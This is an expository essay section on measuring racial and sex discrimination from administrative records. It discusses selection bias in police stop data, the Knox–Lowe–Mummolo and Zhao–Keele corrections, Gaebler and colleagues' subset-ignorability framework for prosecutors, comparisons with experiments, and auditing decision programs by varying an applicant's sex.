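Suppose a bank can make 100 loans, and 100 women and 100 men with identical profiles apply. It lends to 40 of the women and 60 of the men. If one woman had been a man, her chance of a loan would have risen from about 40% to about 60%. But if the bank stopped favouring men, women's chances would rise only to 50%, because ten more loans for women would mean ten fewer for men. Matching estimates the effect of changing one applicant's sex, which is what a single complainant asks about. Someone calculating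 how many women lost loans because of the bank's policy needs the effect of changing the policy.

The problem is more serious when there is only one vacancy. If an employer tosses a coin to choose between an equally qualified woman and man, and the man wins, a matched comparison shows that a man just like her got the job. If she had won, it would have shown that a woman just like him got the job. A court would need to see how the employer filled many vacancies to distinguish chance from discrimination.

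### People who never enter the records

Police records include the people whom officers stopped and leave out those whom they noticed and ignored. Suppose that officers stop 100 Black and 100 white people for serious conduct, such as assault. They also stop 100 Black people for minor conduct, such as jaywalking, but let white people who do the same walk on. They then use force on some of the people they have stopped:

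| Conduct | Black people stopped | Force used | White people stopped | Force used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 100 | 30 | 100 | 20 |
| Minor | 100 | 10 | 0 | – |
| Total | 200 | 40 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

The overall rates of force are equal, although officers use more force on Black people in serious cases. Officers also stop Black people more readily for minor conduct, and these additional stops lower the average for Black people. If officers had stopped 200 Black people for minor conduct and used force at the same rate, the average would have fallen to 16.7%, and the police would have appeared biased against white people.

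Matching on conduct recovers the 10-point gap in serious cases if the file records what each person did and the Black and white people in those cases were otherwise alike. The file must also describe the same conduct in the same way for both races, which is a hard condition to meet because the officer who made the stop usually writes the report. If officers wrote up half of the minor stops of Black people as serious, the file would show force in 35 of 150 serious cases involving Black people, or 23%, and the gap would shrink to about 3 points.

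Even if the records described conduct perfectly, they would include no white people stopped for minor conduct to compare with the Black people who were. Comparing only people who were stopped would also miss discrimination in the stops themselves. Of the 40 uses of force on Black people, 10 followed stops that officers would not have made if those people had been white. Race also accounts for the 10 extra uses in serious cases, which brings the total to 20.

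### Estimating the missing part

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that this problem affects a large body of research. One of their examples is Greg Ridgeway's 2006 study of traffic stops in Oakland, California. Ridgeway used propensity scores to weight the stopped drivers so that drivers of different races had similar recorded circumstances. He then compared citations, searches and the length of stops, and found little evidence of racial bias except in how long stops lasted. The weighting adjusts for differences among the stopped drivers, but it can't show whether police would have stopped the same drivers if they had been white.

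Knox and colleagues study encounters, meaning occasions when an officer sees a civilian. They ask what would have happened if a comparable person of another race had been there instead, so nobody's race has to change. Some encounters would lead to a stop whatever the person's race, and others only if the person belonged to a minority. Let ρ be the share of recorded minority stops that are of the second kind. The average effect of race on the minority civilians whom police stopped is then

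gap in force among stopped people + ρ × rate of force among stopped white people.

In the example, the gap is 0, ρ is one half and the white rate is 20%. The effect is therefore 10 percentage points, or 20 of the 200 Black people, which agrees with the direct count.

The formula depends on these assumptions. Every use of force must appear in the records, and police must never stop a white person in circumstances where they would not stop a minority civilian. In comparable recorded circumstances, the race of the person the officer meets must be as good as random. Officers must also use force at least as often in encounters where they would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only a minority civilian. Knox and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, comparing stopped people understates discrimination whenever some stops are discriminatory, except in the unrealistic case where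 police never use force on white people.

"Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing" applied the correction to about five million pedestrian stops in New York between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had already analysed. Police used force on Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times in these stops. The uncorrected comparison implies that about 10% of these incidents would not have happened if the people had been white. The corrected figure is 39%.

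Most of the corrected figure comes from ρ, which cannot be estimated from the records of force. If white people would have faced 90% as much force once stopped, and police would not have stopped them at all in about a third of the cases, the total is 10% + 0.33 × 90%, or about 40%. Knox and colleagues took ρ from an earlier study that compared stops with arrests in the previous year. A second study supports a similar value. It estimated that 3.8% of stops of white people uncovered the suspected crime, compared with 2.5% of stops of Black people. If stops that police would make regardless of race succeed equally often for both races, at least 1 − 2.5/3.8, or 34%, of the stops of Black people were discriminatory. Both estimates seem reasonable, but someone who rejects them would also have to reject the 39%. In a later *Corrigendum*, Knox and colleagues revisited the values of ρ used in a separate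 set of estimates for different types of force.

The assumption about how often officers use force can also fail. Suppose aggressive officers made the 100 minor stops in the example, and these officers use force on 40% of the people they stop, regardless of the person's race. The records would then show force against 35% of Black people and 20% of white people. This 15-point gap would exaggerate the effect of race on force after a stop, which is 10 points in serious cases and zero in minor ones. It would still understate the combined effect of race on stops and force, which is 25 points.

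Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, warn that effects among stopped people can even have the opposite sign to effects across all encounters. In a hypothetical town where nearly everybody is white, officers would make a stop only if the person was white in 10 of every 100 encounters, and only if the person was Black in another 15. Being Black increases the risk of a stop overall, but because so few people are Black, the recorded stops come mainly from the first kind of encounter, in which a Black person would not have been stopped.

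They propose estimating the ratio of the two groups' risks of force across all encounters. It equals

If police use force only during stops, the force rate per encounter for Black people divided by the rate for white people equals (force rate for stopped Black people / force rate for stopped white people) × (ratio of Black to white people among stops / ratio of Black to white people among encounters).

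If officers in the earlier example saw 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people, the ratio is 1 × 2/1 = 2. This is correct because they used force in 4% of encounters with Black people and 2% of those with white people.

For New York, the uncorrected ratio was 1.29. It rose to 13.6 when Zhao and colleagues took the racial make-up of encounters from a survey of the metropolitan population, and to 32.3 when they used a national survey about contact with the police. None of these estimates adjusts for covariates such as location. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will meet more Black people than a population survey suggests, and the ratio will be too high. Knox and colleagues are also sceptical of using population figures, because police often stop people who live elsewhere. The estimates show that selection could matter a lot, but I would not treat any of them as the size of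 the effect in New York.

Better data would reduce the need for such assumptions. Knox and colleagues suggest using highway cameras to record a random sample of passing cars and linking their number plates to police records. Researchers could then include drivers whom police saw but did not stop, along with their speed and the condition of their cars. This would improve estimates of the overall effect, but Knox and colleagues acknowledge that it would still be impossible to tell whether any individual stop was discriminatory.

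### The effect at one stage

Daniel, the man arrested in Brownsville, asked whether the prosecutor would have charged him if he were white. This question is narrower than whether he would have faced charges if everyone, including the police, had seen him as white. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues argue in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020; journal version 2022) that arrest records can answer the narrower question on average, even if the arrests were discriminatory.

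Like Greiner and Rubin, they treat the prosecutor's perception of race as the cause. The prosecutor forms this perception after the arrest, so it cannot have influenced whom the police arrested. Let Y(b) be the prosecutor's decision about a person if the prosecutor perceives that person as Black, and Y(w) the decision if the prosecutor perceives the same person as white, with 1 meaning a charge. The effect at this stage is the average of Y(b) − Y(w) among arrested people.

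To estimate it, Gaebler and colleagues need overlap and a condition they call subset ignorability:

Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1, for z = b and z = w.

Z is the race the prosecutor perceives, X the recorded covariates, M = 1 means that the police made an arrest, and ⊥ means "is independent of". This is unconfoundedness, restricted to arrested people. Under this condition, Black arrestees with covariates x reveal how often the prosecutor would charge anyone with those covariates whom they perceived as Black, and white arrestees do the same for the other perception. The effect is therefore

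Σₓ (charging rate for Black arrestees with x − charging rate for white arrestees with x) × (share of arrestees with x).

In a simulation by Gaebler and colleagues, officers discriminated both in their arrests and in their reports. The estimates of discrimination by prosecutors were still accurate when the analysis included everything the prosecutors saw: race, criminal history and the officer's report. A false report does not distort the estimate if the analyst has the same report the prosecutor saw, although it may do great harm to the arrested person.

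Leaving out the police report made the estimates too low. In the simulation, police arrested Black people on weaker grounds, so the police reports on them were less incriminating on average, which partly concealed the prosecutors' bias. The published settings imply a shortfall of about 2 percentage points, compared with true effects of 20 to 40 points. This error is modest, but the samples were so large that the 95% confidence intervals included the true effect only 1% to 30% of the time.

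They then examined felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019, in the study that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticised. The covariates included the alleged offence, criminal history, the place and time of the incident, and whether a weapon was involved. They used a regression to adjust for them:

| Comparison | Cases | Charged, before adjustment | Adjusted difference, in points (95% interval) |
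|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 25,918 | 51% and 50% | −0.8 (−1.8 to 0.2) |
| Men and women | 34,871 | 51% and 45% | 2.5 (1.4 to 3.7) |

Most propensity scores were well away from 0 and 1, so overlap was good. But the data lacked some information, such as forensic evidence, and the researchers had to use surnames to infer which people recorded as white were Hispanic.

Gaebler and colleagues tested how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the sign of these estimates. A factor that explained as much as criminal history could not change either sign. One as strong as the alleged offence could reverse the estimate for race and nearly reverse the one for sex. Because the race estimate is already near zero, its sign matters less than how much discrimination a hidden factor could conceal. In their most extreme scenario, where the factor is as strong as all the covariates except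 the offence, the true effect could exceed 13 points. Their conclusion that perceived race and sex had limited effects seems fair if the files contained most of what the prosecutors relied on.

We can infer little about the system as a whole from this result. Prosecutors charged 748 of 1,637 people arrested for drug possession, at nearly the same rate for both races, but 62% of those charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents. Gaebler and colleagues note that such charges could have an unjustified disparate impact even if prosecutors treated equivalent case files the same way.

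### What remains in dispute

In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, a response to an earlier version of this framework, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) call subset ignorability a "knife-edge" condition when applied to police stops. For example, some stopped Black people might be suspected of assault and others of jaywalking, while all stopped white people are suspected of assault. If the records do not distinguish the two offenses, the condition can hold only if officers use force equally often in both kinds of case or if different biases happen to cancel exactly.

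They also identify situations where the condition holds without such a coincidence. If the encounters are comparable to begin with, it holds when police do not discriminate in making stops, or when nothing unrecorded influences both the stop and the use of force. The second situation matters for prosecutors. An officer's suspicion may lead to an arrest, but a prosecutor who sees only the file learns of that suspicion only through the report. If the analyst has the report too, the main obstacle disappears. In a police stop, however, the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and nobody records how suspicious he was.

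The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. According to Knox and colleagues, the earlier version said the formal results held whether there was one decision-maker or two. The later version still allows for some cases with a single decision-maker, such as an officer who glimpses a driver's skin colour and then reads the name on the licence. But it concedes that discrimination in officers' use of force is difficult to measure.

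Gaebler and colleagues and Knox and colleagues still disagree about how to describe the danger. The first group regards it as the familiar problem of omitted variables, which researchers can address by collecting better covariates and testing how much a hidden factor could matter. The second considers it a separate problem that remains even when race is as good as random at the start of an encounter, and prefers to report a range of possible effects. Their "knife-edge" objection seems less decisive than they suggest, because any assumption that an omitted variable causes exactly no bias is equally delicate. In practice, the important question is how large the bias is likely to be. It may be small when studying a prosecutor whose complete files are available, and is probably large when studying an officer whose reasons for a stop are unknown.

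Researchers also disagree about which effect deserves attention. Knox and colleagues object that estimating the second-stage effect means asking how much force an officer would have used on a white jaywalker whom he would never have stopped. The equivalent question about a prosecutor is more natural, because the prosecutor already has the case and we need only imagine that the file records a different race. But a court that wants to know whether the police as a whole treated a Black man worse should also consider the stop.

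### Checking the records against experiments

Experiments can show whether estimates from records are plausible. Gaebler and colleagues compare their result with other studies of prosecutors. In a 2019 experiment, Robertson and colleagues gave prosecutors written cases with the suspect's race varied at random, and found no evidence of racial bias in charging. In 2021, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues reported little evidence of disparate treatment after hiding race in the police narratives that a large prosecutor's office used for real decisions. A 2021 analysis of San Francisco records found that prosecutors charged white people slightly more often than similar Black people.

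A larger study of records suggests the opposite. In 2014, Rehavi and Starr followed nearly 40,000 people through the American federal courts and found that prosecutors' decisions to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences were a main cause of longer sentences for Black defendants. This does not necessarily contradict the experiments, because choosing a more severe charge is a different decision from choosing whether to charge at all, and the prosecutors worked in a different system.

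The agreement between the experiments and the county study is reassuring but limited. The prosecutors in the 2019 experiment knew their answers would affect no one, and none of these comparisons used both methods on the same decisions. A stronger test would estimate the effect of race from one office's past files, then hide or vary race in new files of the same kind. If the two estimates differed, the office's records would probably be missing something important.

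When researchers can't run an experiment, they can look for situations in which race had little chance to affect who entered the records. In 2006, Grogger and Ridgeway compared traffic stops made before and after dark, since officers can see a driver's race less easily at night. In 2018, Jeremy West studied car accidents, arguing that whether the attending officer and the driver are of the same race is close to random. These designs help with selection into the records, but only for the kinds of stops and accidents they cover. Researchers using the first design must also account for differences in who drives at night.

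### When a program makes the decision

Most of these difficulties disappear if an auditor can run the program that made a decision and knows all its inputs. The auditor can enter Ana's application once as a woman and once as a man, and compare the results to find the direct effect of sex on the decision about her. No hidden fact can distort the comparison, because the program uses only inputs the auditor knows. Overlap is unnecessary, because the auditor can enter a male applicant with a profile that no real man has. Selection into the records does not matter, because the auditor can enter people who never applied. If the program ranks applicants against one another, the auditor should keep the rest of the pool unchanged.

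The test requires the version of the program that the bank used when it made the decision, and repeated runs if the program has a random element. The test is harder to apply to a program that reads free text, because a first name or a women's college may still reveal the applicant's sex after the word "woman" is deleted. It measures only the direct use of sex, so a program that never receives sex as an input will pass even if it relies on a close proxy.

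Many decisions involve both a program and a person. If a program gives Ana a score and a loan officer then decides whether to approve her loan, querying the program tests only the score. An analyst can match on the score to study the officer's decision, but anything the officer saw and did not write down could again bias the comparison.

A complainant without access to the program still has to rely on matching, but records of a program's decisions are better evidence than records of human judgement. Unless it has a random element, a program must give the same decision to two people of the same sex with identical inputs. So if a bank keeps its program secret but discloses every input and the values it used for each applicant, unconfoundedness holds automatically. The remaining difficulty is finding men whose inputs are close enough to Ana's.
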